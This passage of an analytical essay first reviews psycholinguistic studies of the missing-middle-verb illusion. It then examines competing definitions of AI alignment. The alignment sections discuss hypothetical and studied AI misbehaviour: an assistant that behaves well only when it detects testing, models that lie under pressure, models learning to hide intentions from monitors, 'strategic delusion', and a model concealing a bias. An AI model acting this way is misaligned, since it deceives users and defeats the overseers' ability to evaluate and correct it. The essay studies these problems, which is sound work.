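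Gibson and Thomas thought that readers run out of memory and forget that the middle verb is still to come. In *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues work through the calculation for this sentence, slightly shortened here: "The apartment that the maid who the service had sent was cleaning was well decorated." After the word "service", the reader is still expecting several things. Each takes up one unit of memory for every new person or thing introduced since the reader began to expect it, except the main verb, which takes up none.

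| What the reader still expects after "service" | Cost |
|---|---|
| The main verb, for the apartment | 0 |
| A verb for the maid | 2 |
| A place for the apartment as the thing she cleans | 2 |
| A verb for the service | 1 |
| A place for the maid as the person it sends | 1 |

Gibson and Thomas assumed that the total, 6 units, is more than a reader can manage. The expectations connected with the maid's verb account for 4 of the 6, so the reader drops them and then expects only two verbs. As a result, a sentence with two verbs looks complete, and a sentence with all three seems to have one too many.

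Häussler and Bader point out that if expectations faded with time alone, readers would lose the main verb first, because that expectation is the oldest. Gibson and Thomas therefore needed the rule about costs to predict that readers forget the middle verb instead. But their explanation also had consequences that they had not built into it. Readers should slow down at or just after the last verb of a complete sentence, because they no longer expect it. And since working memory is a general human capacity, the same thing should happen in other languages.

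### German readers notice the gap

Vasishth and colleagues tested both consequences in seven experiments published in 2010. English speakers read sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice," either complete or without "hurt". In most experiments, readers pressed a key to reveal the next word and hide the one before, and a computer recorded the time between presses. In the others, a camera tracked the readers' eyes.

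The English results supported Gibson and Thomas. People read the last verb or the word after it faster when the middle verb was missing, so the ungrammatical sentence was easier to read. In German, people slowed down at the last verb when the middle one was missing, as if they had been expecting the missing verb. This contradicted both Gibson and Thomas's theory and Gibson's later one, which attributes the difficulty to the effort of linking verbs to distant nouns. Both theories had predicted that German readers would behave like English readers.

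German and English differ in more than one way, however. German relative clauses always end in their verb, so German readers get a lot of practice at waiting for verbs. German also requires commas around relative clauses, so readers might simply have noticed that a comma was missing. Vasishth and colleagues therefore ran two more English experiments with commas in the sentences, and the illusion persisted. As they pointed out, this didn't rule out the comma explanation, because German readers are much more used to relying on commas. They concluded that people's ability to keep a verb in mind depends on experience with their language.

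Engelmann and Vasishth, in *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German*, then tried to show that experience was enough to produce both results. They trained simple recurrent networks, the kind Christiansen used, on two small artificial languages that resembled English and German. Subject and object relative clauses were equally common in each language, so their frequency couldn't explain the outcome. Ten networks were trained for each language, each on 10,000 random sentences. The networks trained on the English-like language made smaller prediction errors when the middle verb was missing. Those trained on the German-like language did slightly better with complete sentences, but only at the word after the last verb.

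Engelmann and Vasishth also removed the commas from the German-like language, a change that would be unnatural to test on German readers. The networks then preferred the ungrammatical sentences, as the English ones had. So the networks' German pattern depended on the commas, and practice with verbs at the end of clauses did not explain it. They cautioned that people may well use commas differently, because networks of this type are especially good at patterns that require only counting, such as matching one comma with another.

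### Dutch as a test of the comma explanation

Dutch was a useful language to test next because its relative clauses end in a verb, as German ones do, but don't need commas. Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth (2016), in *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses*, found that 24 Dutch readers slowed down when the middle verb of a Dutch sentence was missing. The effect was weak, and clearest two words after the last verb, but it went in the same direction as in German. This suggests that commas aren't the whole explanation for people.

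The Dutch and English sentences were not perfectly matched. Because of an ambiguity in Dutch, the researchers had to use relative clauses like "the daughter who found the sister", which are generally easier than "the daughter who the sister found". They argue that this can't explain the difference between the languages, because readers have to keep just as many nouns and expected verbs in mind in both.

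Frank and colleagues then gave English sentences to German and Dutch speakers who knew English well. If practice with German or Dutch had improved these people's memory for unfinished clauses, they should have noticed the missing verb in English too. But they read the ungrammatical sentences faster, as native English speakers do. Vasishth, who also worked on this study, had suggested with other colleagues in 2010 that verb-final languages make expectations of upcoming verbs more robust. This result counts against that explanation. The improved memory might work only in the first language, but Frank and colleagues think this unlikely, since other studies suggest that bilingual people have the same memory capacity in both languages.

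Frank and colleagues preferred an explanation by the statistics of each language. Three verbs in a row are much rarer in English than in Dutch or German, so an English reader who has seen two doesn't expect a third. To check this, they used one network that had learned from more than 10 million sentences of ordinary Dutch and English. They measured how unexpected the network found a word by its surprisal:

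surprisal = −log P(word | the words before it)

A word to which the network gives a very high probability has a surprisal near zero. At the word after the last verb, average surprisal in Dutch was 3.49 for complete sentences and 4.40 when the middle verb was missing. In English it was 2.46 for complete sentences and 2.15 with the verb missing. The same network therefore gave opposite results in the two languages, as the human readers had. The match wasn't perfect, because Frank and colleagues thought the readers' difficulty in English began one word earlier, at the last verb, where the network's surprisal didn't differ reliably between the two kinds of sentence.

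### A disagreement about German

Reading times show when someone hesitates, but not whether they think a sentence is acceptable. In *Judgements about double-embedded relative clauses differ between languages*, Frank and Ernst (2018) asked people to rate how comprehensible sentences were. Häussler and Bader asked German students to mark sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical with no time limit, and timed other German students as they read. Their results complicate the contrast between English and German.

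| Sentences | Measure | Complete | Middle verb missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Comprehensibility, from 1 to 7 | 3.45 | 3.99 |
| Dutch | Comprehensibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.04 | 3.39 |
| German, in a main clause | Judged grammatical | 81% | 33% |
| German, after "I have heard that" | Judged grammatical | 81% | 41% |
| German, after "I think that" | Time on the last verb | 1,066 ms | 953 ms |

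The English and Dutch ratings agree with the reading times, and Frank and Ernst found the same contrast when they gave the same Dutch speakers sentences in both languages. In German, Häussler and Bader found that people accepted a third or more of the sentences with a missing verb, which they counted as an illusion. Frank and Ernst replied that people accepted complete sentences far more often, whereas in English the incomplete sentences do at least as well as the complete ones.

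They partly disagree about what to call an illusion, but German readers are not immune to it. In the judgement data, German readers sometimes overlook the missing verb, though much less often than English readers do. The reading times are stronger evidence. When the relative clauses came in the middle of a sentence that began with "I think that", German readers got through the last verb faster if the middle one was missing, as English readers do. Vasishth and colleagues had put their relative clauses at the start of the sentence, where Häussler and Bader think the illusion is weaker.

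Häussler and Bader also tested their own explanation, that similar items compete in memory. When the second verb arrives, two clauses still need a verb, and the reader may attach it to the wrong one. They argued that a clause is easier to remember when it comes first in the sentence, so readers should then be more likely to notice that its verb is missing. In their experiment, people accepted a sentence without its main verb only 10% of the time. When the same clause followed "I have heard that", they accepted it without its verb 33% of the time. Gibson and Thomas's explanation does not easily account for this increase, because it assumes that the reader forgets only the middle verb.

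More recent results cast doubt on whether the statistics of a language fully explain the illusion. In *Two ways into the hall of mirrors*, McCurdy, Christian and colleagues (2025) measured surprisal in modern language models, which learn from far more text than the earlier networks. The Dutch models favoured complete sentences, as Dutch readers do. The largest English models showed the illusion, but medium-sized ones favoured the complete sentences. The larger German models showed the illusion on the same sentences where Vasishth's German readers had not.

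McCurdy and colleagues also tried combining statistics with forgetting. Richard Futrell and others had proposed that readers forget some of the earlier words and fill the gaps with whatever is common in their language. German readers should then recover the missing expectation more often than English readers, because clauses that end in verbs are more common in German. McCurdy and colleagues trained models that forgot between 20% and 80% of the words. At high rates of forgetting the illusion appeared, but in both languages. They concluded that exposure and memory both matter but neither fully explains how people read these sentences.

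### When the interfering factor is wrong

Researchers could test these explanations because each specified an interfering factor and predicted how behaviour would change with it. They also had evidence about the factor from elsewhere, such as the frog-on-the-napkin experiment, so they couldn't redefine it to fit an inconvenient result. They could also look at a case where the factor should have a different effect, as Omaki did with Japanese word order. The test of island effects fell short because nobody had shown that the memory scores measured the factor the explanation specified.

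Gibson and Thomas's explanation met the same standard, and its prediction turned out to be false. The explanation combines the claim that readers know a grammar that requires all three verbs with the claim that overloaded memory makes readers of any language forget the middle one. Together, these claims predict that German readers won't notice when the middle verb is missing. In Vasishth's experiments they did notice, so at least one of the claims is false. It is probably not the claim about grammar, because a reader who knows that a third verb is due ought to notice when it doesn't come, if nothing interferes. The natural conclusion is that the claim about memory is false, at least as a claim about every language.

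The German result doesn't establish *C* either, because Engelmann and Vasishth's networks stored no rules and also did better with the complete German sentences. English readers' comprehension scores give *C* little support. In the experiments without commas, they correctly answered between 54% and 58% of yes-or-no questions about the complete sentences, where guessing would give about 50%. Vasishth and colleagues warn against reading much into these scores, because they asked the questions only to make people pay attention. A defender of competence would add that something other than overload may have interfered.

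Defenders of competence have a further difficulty if the new interfering factor is experience. A reader's expectations about which words usually follow which are themselves learned knowledge of English, and a usage-based linguist would say they are a large part of knowing the language. A shortage of memory is clearly separate from knowledge of English, so it makes sense to say that it interferes with that knowledge. To say the same of experience, defenders have to claim that knowing which sentences are common is different from knowing which are allowed, and that the first can obscure the second.

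Practice might help to decide this. Frank and colleagues suggested that English readers would stop falling for the illusion if they saw enough doubly embedded sentences, although it did not weaken noticeably during their experiments. If longer practice did work, defenders could say that it had let readers use knowledge they already had, and critics could say that the readers had learned something new. Improvement that spread to kinds of embedded sentence the readers had not practised would be easier to explain if they had known a general rule all along, while improvement only on the practised kind would favour the critics.

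## What definitions of alignment count as a failure

Linguists who argue about competence at least agree that it would be knowledge of a language, but people who call an AI system aligned may be referring to its outputs, what it is trying to do, or what it understands. An excuse that works under one of these definitions can be irrelevant under another, or even count against the developer.

### Outputs that fall short

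Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, identify three concepts of alignment in machine learning research. The simplest, which they call task reliability, counts an AI system as aligned if it does what people want it to do. Any shortfall from the best possible output counts as misalignment. They trace the current form of this idea to OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. That paper called language models misaligned because they can produce untruthful, toxic or just unhelpful text.

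This definition excuses no errors. A translation program that gets a rare word wrong is misaligned to that extent, even if no program could have known the word. Every existing system is somewhat misaligned by this standard, so anyone who calls a system aligned in this sense must mean it falls short rarely enough or by little enough. Once they specify how rarely or by how little, testers could find the claim false.

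The paper's second concept also looks at what a system produces, but judges it by its effects on society. A recommender system that gets as many clicks as its designers hoped would count as reliable, but it would fail by this standard if it made people addicted or more polarized. The third concept counts a system as misaligned if it aims to bring about undesirable effects in the real world, and the people who use this concept worry mostly about highly capable future systems.

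### Able to do better

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI proposed a definition that takes account of what a system could have done. They were testing Codex, a model that continues computer programs. Suppose that the user would prefer output *A* but the model gives output *B*. The model is misaligned if it is also:

1. capable of giving *A* instead, and
2. capable of telling situations where the user wants *A* from situations where the user wants *B*.

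A model counts as "capable" of a task here even if it doesn't normally show the ability, as long as a different prompt or a little further training brings it out. It also counts as capable of one task if it can do another that requires the first.

The researchers tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Before each problem they put three solved ones, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong, such as by counting one step too far. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex could write better code than it did. They didn't test the second condition, but assumed that a little training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction.

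They also considered the excuse that the buggy code might have been so unlike anything Codex had learned from that Codex wasn't capable of writing good code after seeing it. They thought this unlikely, because Codex had learned from plenty of bad code with similar bugs. That argument is reasonable, but an experiment would have been better. For instance, they could have shown Codex correct programs that were just as unusual as the buggy ones. If its code had been equally bad after those, unfamiliarity would have been the likely cause.

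The two conditions are enough to establish that a model is misaligned, but the researchers did not claim that every misaligned model meets them. It can also be hard to say what the user would prefer. Programmers want code that works, but they also want it to be short and easy to read, so code that is worse in one respect isn't necessarily worse overall.

### Trying to do what people want

The OpenAI researchers wanted something they could measure, because they found it unclear how to apply an older definition to a model like Codex. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had given that definition in 2018: an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this "intent alignment" and said a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

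Christiano compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer wants them is also aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned.

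This narrow definition excuses every sincere mistake, including disastrous ones. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. At first he defended the definition partly because he thought the problems it leaves out were much less urgent. He later regretted using a definition to set priorities, but still thought it worth discussing those problems separately from the ones it covers. Some of the problems it leaves out are serious. A system that sincerely tried to help people think about morality might persuade them of a bad argument and still count as perfectly aligned.

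Christiano also admitted that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to have a motive. He rejected the idea that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded, since evolution selected humans for reproducing but it doesn't follow that people are trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Another difficulty is that "trying" doesn't specify a motive. A builder may do exactly what a client wants, but only for the money. Some people would call an AI system with a similar motive aligned, while others would say it has to share the person's goals.

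### Understanding what is at stake

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, are concerned with what a system understands. What they call strong alignment requires:

1. an understanding of what human values are,
2. the ability to reason about the intentions of people and other agents, and
3. the ability to represent what effects actions will cause.

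A system that behaves well without this understanding is only weakly aligned. For example, it might protect people's privacy by following a list of data it must not disclose, without understanding why privacy matters to them. Khamassi and colleagues think dignity is much harder to protect this way, because nobody can list in advance everything that would violate it.

They tried several scenarios on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. In one, a man wants a recipe for a fish that has been in his freezer since before a week-long power cut. One of the three chatbots immediately warned him that the fish might be unsafe, while the other two suggested recipes. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether the fish was safe, it explained the dangers of thawing and refreezing food but didn't notice that they applied to this fish. These chatbots are long out of date, but the scenario illustrates what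 the definition counts as a failure, which is having a relevant fact and not recognizing a situation where it matters.

On this definition, a system can give a correct answer and still fail, since it may be right only because it has learned what people usually say. Mistakes are not always failures either, because Khamassi and colleagues expect a strongly aligned system to sometimes make the kinds of mistakes people make.

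They also concede that a system could meet all three conditions and still be misaligned, because it ranks values differently from us or intends to be misaligned. They distinguish moral competence, which is understanding human values, from moral agency, which also involves having intentions. A con artist, for instance, may understand honesty and trust better than their victims do.

### Knowledge that counts against the system

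"Aligned competence", the lasting state that is supposed to lie behind a system's outputs, could therefore mean at least three things. The health assistant from the earlier example illustrates them:

- *Knowing what is wanted.* The assistant can tell that the user, who is asking for reassurance, would still rather hear about a danger than come to harm.
- *Being able to do it.* The assistant has the medical facts and can give the warning, even late in a long conversation.
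- *Being disposed to do it.* The assistant will give the warning unless something interferes.

When Jeffrey Lidz types "langauge", evidence that he knows the spelling supports his excuse, because the question was whether he knew it. Similar evidence can count against the assistant. Suppose that testers ask about the same two medicines in a new conversation, and the assistant explains the danger and adds that anyone taking them would want to know. On the capability definition, this answer helps to prove the assistant misaligned, because the assistant knew what was wanted and could have done it, but did something else. The developer might still present the answer as proof that the assistant is fundamentally sound.

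Researchers already use evidence of knowledge this way to detect lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate dishonesty from ignorance, which many earlier tests had confused. It compares what is true (*T*), what the model believes (*B*) and what the model states (*S*). The model is mistaken if *B* differs from *T*, and it is lying if *S* differs from *B* and it means its audience to accept *S*.

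They find *B* by asking the model a factual question three times with no pressure to answer falsely, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement for an organization that the truth would embarrass. They don't count the model's statement as a lie if it is evasive, or if its answers to the factual questions were inconsistent, which they take to mean that it has no belief on the subject.

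Ren and colleagues ran 1,500 such tests on models available by early 2025. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the proportion of lies ranged from about 27% to 63%. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (rank correlation −0.60). So, at least among those models, the ones that knew more were not generally more disposed to share what they knew.

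Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that claim new evidence has come to light, because such a prompt might change what a model believes, and a false statement would then be an honest mistake. However, they built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each answer, so a developer could still say that a model under pressure had become confused. Models acknowledged having lied when asked afterwards, which is some evidence against that explanation.

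Even if everyone agrees that the health assistant knew about the danger, its developer could reply that it wasn't capable of giving the warning in those 10 conversations. This depends on what "capable" means. If it means having the ability in general, then any slip by a capable system is misalignment, even a pure fluke. If it means having the ability at that very moment, the developer can always say that the assistant lacked it, with the wrong answer as the only evidence needed. It seems more sensible to ask whether the system succeeds in conditions very similar to those in which it failed. The assistant gave the warning in 90 of the 100 long conversations, which is decent evidence that length and pressure don't remove its ability.

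The other reply is that the assistant might be disposed to warn people even though something in a long conversation sometimes prevents it. In the same way, a glass in thick padding is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Of the three meanings of aligned competence, only this one gives the developer an excuse for a system that knows what is wanted and can do it. But we can find out whether a glass is fragile by taking the padding off, so the developer needs to explain what in the conversation corresponds to the padding.

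### Three cases under the four definitions

The differences are easier to see if we apply the definitions to the same three cases. In the first, an assistant says two medicines are safe to take together because doctors discovered the danger only after its training had ended. The second is the assistant that gave 10 wrong answers in 100 long conversations. The third is an assistant that aims to keep people talking for as long as possible and gives unwelcome warnings only when it detects that someone is testing it. So far, testers have seen only its behaviour in tests.

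| Definition | Ignorant mistake | 10 wrong answers in 100 | Good only when watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Misaligned | Misaligned in those 10 answers | Passes every test |
| Capability | Not shown to be misaligned | Misaligned, if it could have given the warning and could tell that the user needed it | Not shown to be misaligned by the tests |
| Intention | Aligned, if it was trying to help | Depends on whether it was trying to help | Misaligned, if trying to help only in order to pass tests doesn't count |
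| Understanding | One missing fact doesn't show a lack of understanding | The wrong answers alone don't settle it | May meet all three conditions and still be misaligned |

The developer and the critic are arguing about whether the assistant was trying to protect the user or to please when it gave the 10 wrong answers. The intention definition comes closest to addressing this. They could agree on everything the other three definitions cover and still disagree about what the assistant was trying to do.

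The watched assistant is the most worrying of the three, but it does best in tests. The capability definition would count it as misaligned only once someone saw it leave out a warning when it thought nobody was testing it, since until then there is no bad output to judge. After that, its good behaviour in tests would count against it, because it would show that the assistant knew what people wanted and could do it.

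Under the intention definition, whether the assistant counts as misaligned depends on what "trying" means. During a test, the assistant tries to give the answer that people want, as the builder tries to satisfy the client. Anyone who calls it misaligned has to mean that it is trying for the wrong reason, or that it would stop trying if its reason went away. The third concept described by Jha and colleagues is meant to exclude this kind of system. Researchers who use that concept fear that a very capable system would have a reason to hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere.

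### Judging by outputs alone

These problems all come from claims about a hidden state, so one response is to define alignment without it. A developer would then promise only that a system will produce certain outputs in certain situations, at some minimum rate. If it doesn't, the developer has broken the promise, whatever the system knew or was trying to do.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes a good case for a standard of this kind, though it applies the standard to an AI system's statements and not to alignment as a whole. It distinguishes honesty, which means stating only what one believes, from truthfulness, which means stating only what is true. We can check truthfulness just by comparing the system's statements with the world, but to check honesty we need to know what it means for an AI system to believe something.

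Evans and colleagues also point out a loophole in judging systems by their honesty. Suppose a company's sales assistant earns more if it tells customers that a product is safe, and inspectors check only whether it believes what it says. Training could then produce an assistant that sincerely believes the product is safe, whatever the evidence. They call this "strategic delusion". The intention definition has a similar weakness, since it excuses sincere mistakes regardless of whether someone profited from them.

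The obvious objection to judging by outputs is that it treats honest mistakes as failures. An assistant that had no way of knowing about a newly discovered danger gets the same mark as one that knew and kept quiet. That doesn't help anyone fix the problem, because the first assistant needs more information and the second needs different aims. More information might even make the second one more dangerous. Jha and colleagues note that people who worry about AI systems taking control can have reason to oppose research that reduces factual errors, because it also makes the systems more capable.

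Evans and colleagues have a partial answer. Because perfect truthfulness is impossible, they propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as too likely to be false. Under this standard, we would excuse the health assistant's mistake about a danger discovered last week, but not one about a danger listed in every reference book. The excuse depends on what comparable systems can do, which outsiders can check, rather than on what this assistant believed. The standard still doesn't distinguish a careless system from a deceitful one. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might also consider honesty, or whether a false statement was motivated or random.

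The watched assistant is a harder problem. If the promise covers everything the assistant will ever do, its behaviour when nobody is watching breaks the promise, and the definition classifies it correctly. But testers see only a sample of its outputs, and this assistant behaves differently outside the sample. A proof also shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's aims, so even a very large sample might leave them unclear. Training against bad outputs can make matters worse. Jha and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. If developers train it not to write anything objectionable, it may learn to hide its intentions while some of its undesirable behaviour continues.

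Testers also have to choose which situations to include. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, points out that AI models are useful precisely because they can respond to so many kinds of users, prompts, tools and topics. No test covers them all. Suppose the health assistant makes no mistakes in short conversations and gives wrong answers in 10% of long ones where the user wants reassurance. If *q* is the proportion of conversations of the second kind, its overall error rate is:

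error rate = (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × 10%

If 1 conversation in 100 is of that kind, the error rate is 0.1%. If half of them are, it is 5%. Whether a developer keeps a promise of an error rate below 1% therefore depends on the choice of situations, even though the assistant is the same.

Jha and colleagues add that checking whether a system does a particular task well is usually easier than checking that it avoids all the ways of going wrong. Their example is a model that gets better at mathematical tests but invents facts more often, as happened with some of OpenAI's models. Whether that model has become more aligned depends on which outputs people look at.

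A developer can still make the old excuse by choosing which situations to test. One who used to say that long conversations confuse the assistant might now say that they are not a fair test and leave them out. Stephen Crain and Rosalind Thornton left themselves a similar excuse when they expected children to do as well as adults only on a properly constructed task. Requiring the developer to publish the list of situations before testing starts is still an improvement, because everyone can then see what the promise leaves out, such as long conversations.

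But the list can't include situations nobody has thought of. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes one of the main difficulties as ensuring that models don't generalize in misaligned ways, which means behaving badly when they apply what they learned in training to new circumstances. Someone who judges by outputs alone can report how often a system has behaved well so far. But to predict what it will do in circumstances unlike any tested, they need some view about what produces the good behaviour, which is again a claim about something behind the outputs.

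## Why outputs alone cannot refute an unrestricted excuse

The developer explains the health assistant's answers by saying that it aims to protect the user and sometimes fails, while the critic says that it aims to please and is good at it. Each explanation combines an aim with a claim about how well the assistant acts on it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if we put no limits on how an agent turns its aims into actions, we can learn nothing about those aims from its behaviour.

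Their paper is about working out what people want from what they do, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to people, but some of the paper's other arguments do.

### Any aim can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three mathematical objects:

- A *policy*, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation.
- A *reward function*, *R*, gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. Higher numbers mean that the action serves the agent's aims better.
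- A *planner*, *p*, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

A planner and a reward function together explain a policy if

p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Someone who keeps buying lottery tickets could have a reward function that favours saving and a planner that is bad at probability, or a good planner and a reward function that favours gambling.

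Suppose an observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent longer would add no information. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses the planner p that returns π for every reward function, including *R*, so p(R) = π. This proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, because a planner can be any function from reward functions to policies, including one that ignores the reward.

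This problem is worse than that of an assistant that behaves well only when watched. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that a finite set of tests can fail to distinguish such an assistant from an aligned one, but seeing what it does outside the tests would expose it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer has already seen what the agent does in every situation and still can't rule out any aim.

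### Three explanations of the same conversations

The policies in the paper always give the same action in the same situation, so we can treat the full text of each conversation as a separate situation. The assistant's policy then warns in the short conversations and in 90 of the long ones, and calls the combination safe in the other 10. Each of the three pairs below produces exactly this policy. Each cell shows the reward for warning before the slash and the reward for calling the combination safe after it.

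| Aim | Short conversations and the 90 | The 10 | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the user | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | Picks the higher number, except in the 10 |
| Please the user | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | Always picks the higher number |
| Displease the user | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | Always picks the lower number |

The developer makes a protective aim fit the outputs by adjusting the planner, while the critic keeps the planner perfect and adjusts the reward. The user wanted reassurance in all 100 conversations, so the critic has to suppose that in 90 of them a warning would still have pleased the user more, perhaps because a careless answer would have looked bad. Like the developer's adjustment, this assumption is chosen to fit the outputs.

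The idea that the assistant wants to annoy its users and fails every time seems silly because we assume that agents tend to do what they want. That is a very good assumption, but the 100 conversations don't support it, since they fit equally well with the assumption that agents tend to do the opposite of what they want.

The choice between these pairs matters when someone tries to improve the assistant, because fixing the planner should remove the wrong answers only if the developer's pair is correct.

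### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then give three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce a policy without explaining anything about it:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
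| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows π |
| 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

These pairs are almost as simple as any explanation can be. To see why, start with the simplest pair that yields π, whatever it is. One extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for that pair into a program for π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If all the extra instructions together have length *c*, then

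K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

*c* is small in any reasonable programming language. A similar argument works for reversed aims. If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function, and writing them down takes little more than two extra minus signs. So the explanation that a system wants to displease people and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that it wants to please them and always succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

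They still have to show that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases. For example, an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

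This argument is not very convincing. The true pair can be complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for π might work by applying the true planner to the true reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair plus a few extra instructions, so strictly preferring the simplest pair would correctly select the true one. The evidence about chocolate and wine also has no bearing on AI systems.

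The reversed pair is harder to exclude because it is only slightly longer, and switching to another programming language could cancel the difference. A rule that depends on the choice of programming language is a poor way to decide whether an assistant wants to help people.

### Assuming how the agent chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and researchers make them about language models.

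Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to recover a language model's aims from its outputs. They trained a model to be less toxic, using a program that scores toxicity as the reward, so they knew what the right answer was. They then paired the trained model's outputs with the original model's. To infer the reward, they assumed that the probability of preferring output *A* to output *B* is

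P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(R(A) − R(B))))

where α is a fixed positive number. This means that outputs with a higher reward usually win, and that a bigger difference in reward makes the choice more reliable. As the researchers added data, the range of plausible rewards narrowed. When they trained the original model on the reward they had inferred, its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real one.

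The method worked here, but the formula is a planner. If Bou and colleagues had made α negative, thereby assuming that the model tends to choose what it values less, the same data would have supported the opposite reward just as strongly. They had good reason not to, since they had trained the model and knew what they had rewarded. The developer and the critic, however, don't have an agreed answer to check against.

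Other assumptions also let observers learn a limited amount from behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive bounds on what anyone could then predict about its behaviour in new environments.

### Looking inside the network

The theorem is only about outputs, but a developer can also inspect the network, change it and examine how it was trained. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate why this might help. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards.

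If Alice calls because she wants the money, she has probably calculated from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. But she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she has judged from his confidence that he does have them. She makes the same move in both cases, although her aims are opposite. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for. A computer program might have a variable called "chance of winning" that measures something else.

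The parts of a neural network don't come with labels, so researchers have to find out what they stand for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, one move at a time. They also trained a small classifier to decode, from the network's internal activity, a map of what the model took each square to contain. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were the best moves on the decoded map. This suggests that in those cases the model was trying to reach the goal but was mistaken about where things were.

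This is the kind of evidence the developer of the health assistant needs, because it supports an excuse with something other than the bad output itself. But it isn't conclusive. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the decoded map by chance, and the map may include the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's. When the researchers altered the network's activity in a single layer at the points where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the decoded map.

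Another experiment by Arghal and colleagues has the same ambiguity as the medicine example. They put a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Perhaps training had given the model a slight aim of collecting keys, or perhaps its only aim was to reach the goal and it mistakenly treated the key as useful. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions conflicted with associations from training, such as the usual role of keys in games, but that could be true on either view.

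Another way to investigate an aim is to make an outcome certain and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). For example, an assistant that withholds warnings to please the user should have no reason to withhold them if the user is sure to be pleased anyway. But this method also assumes that the planner behaves roughly like a rational agent.

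Knowing how a system was trained doesn't always reveal its aims. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues had trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or it might have just picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, but they say that finding out would take further investigation, even though the rewards are known. More generally, they think attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that the evidence may leave more than one answer open.

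Access to the network helps because an explanation must then fit the network's internal activity and training as well as its outputs. This rules out many planners that outputs alone would allow, but it may still leave more than one.

### What the excuse costs

Armstrong and Mindermann also express the problem in probabilities. The probability of a policy, given an aim, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

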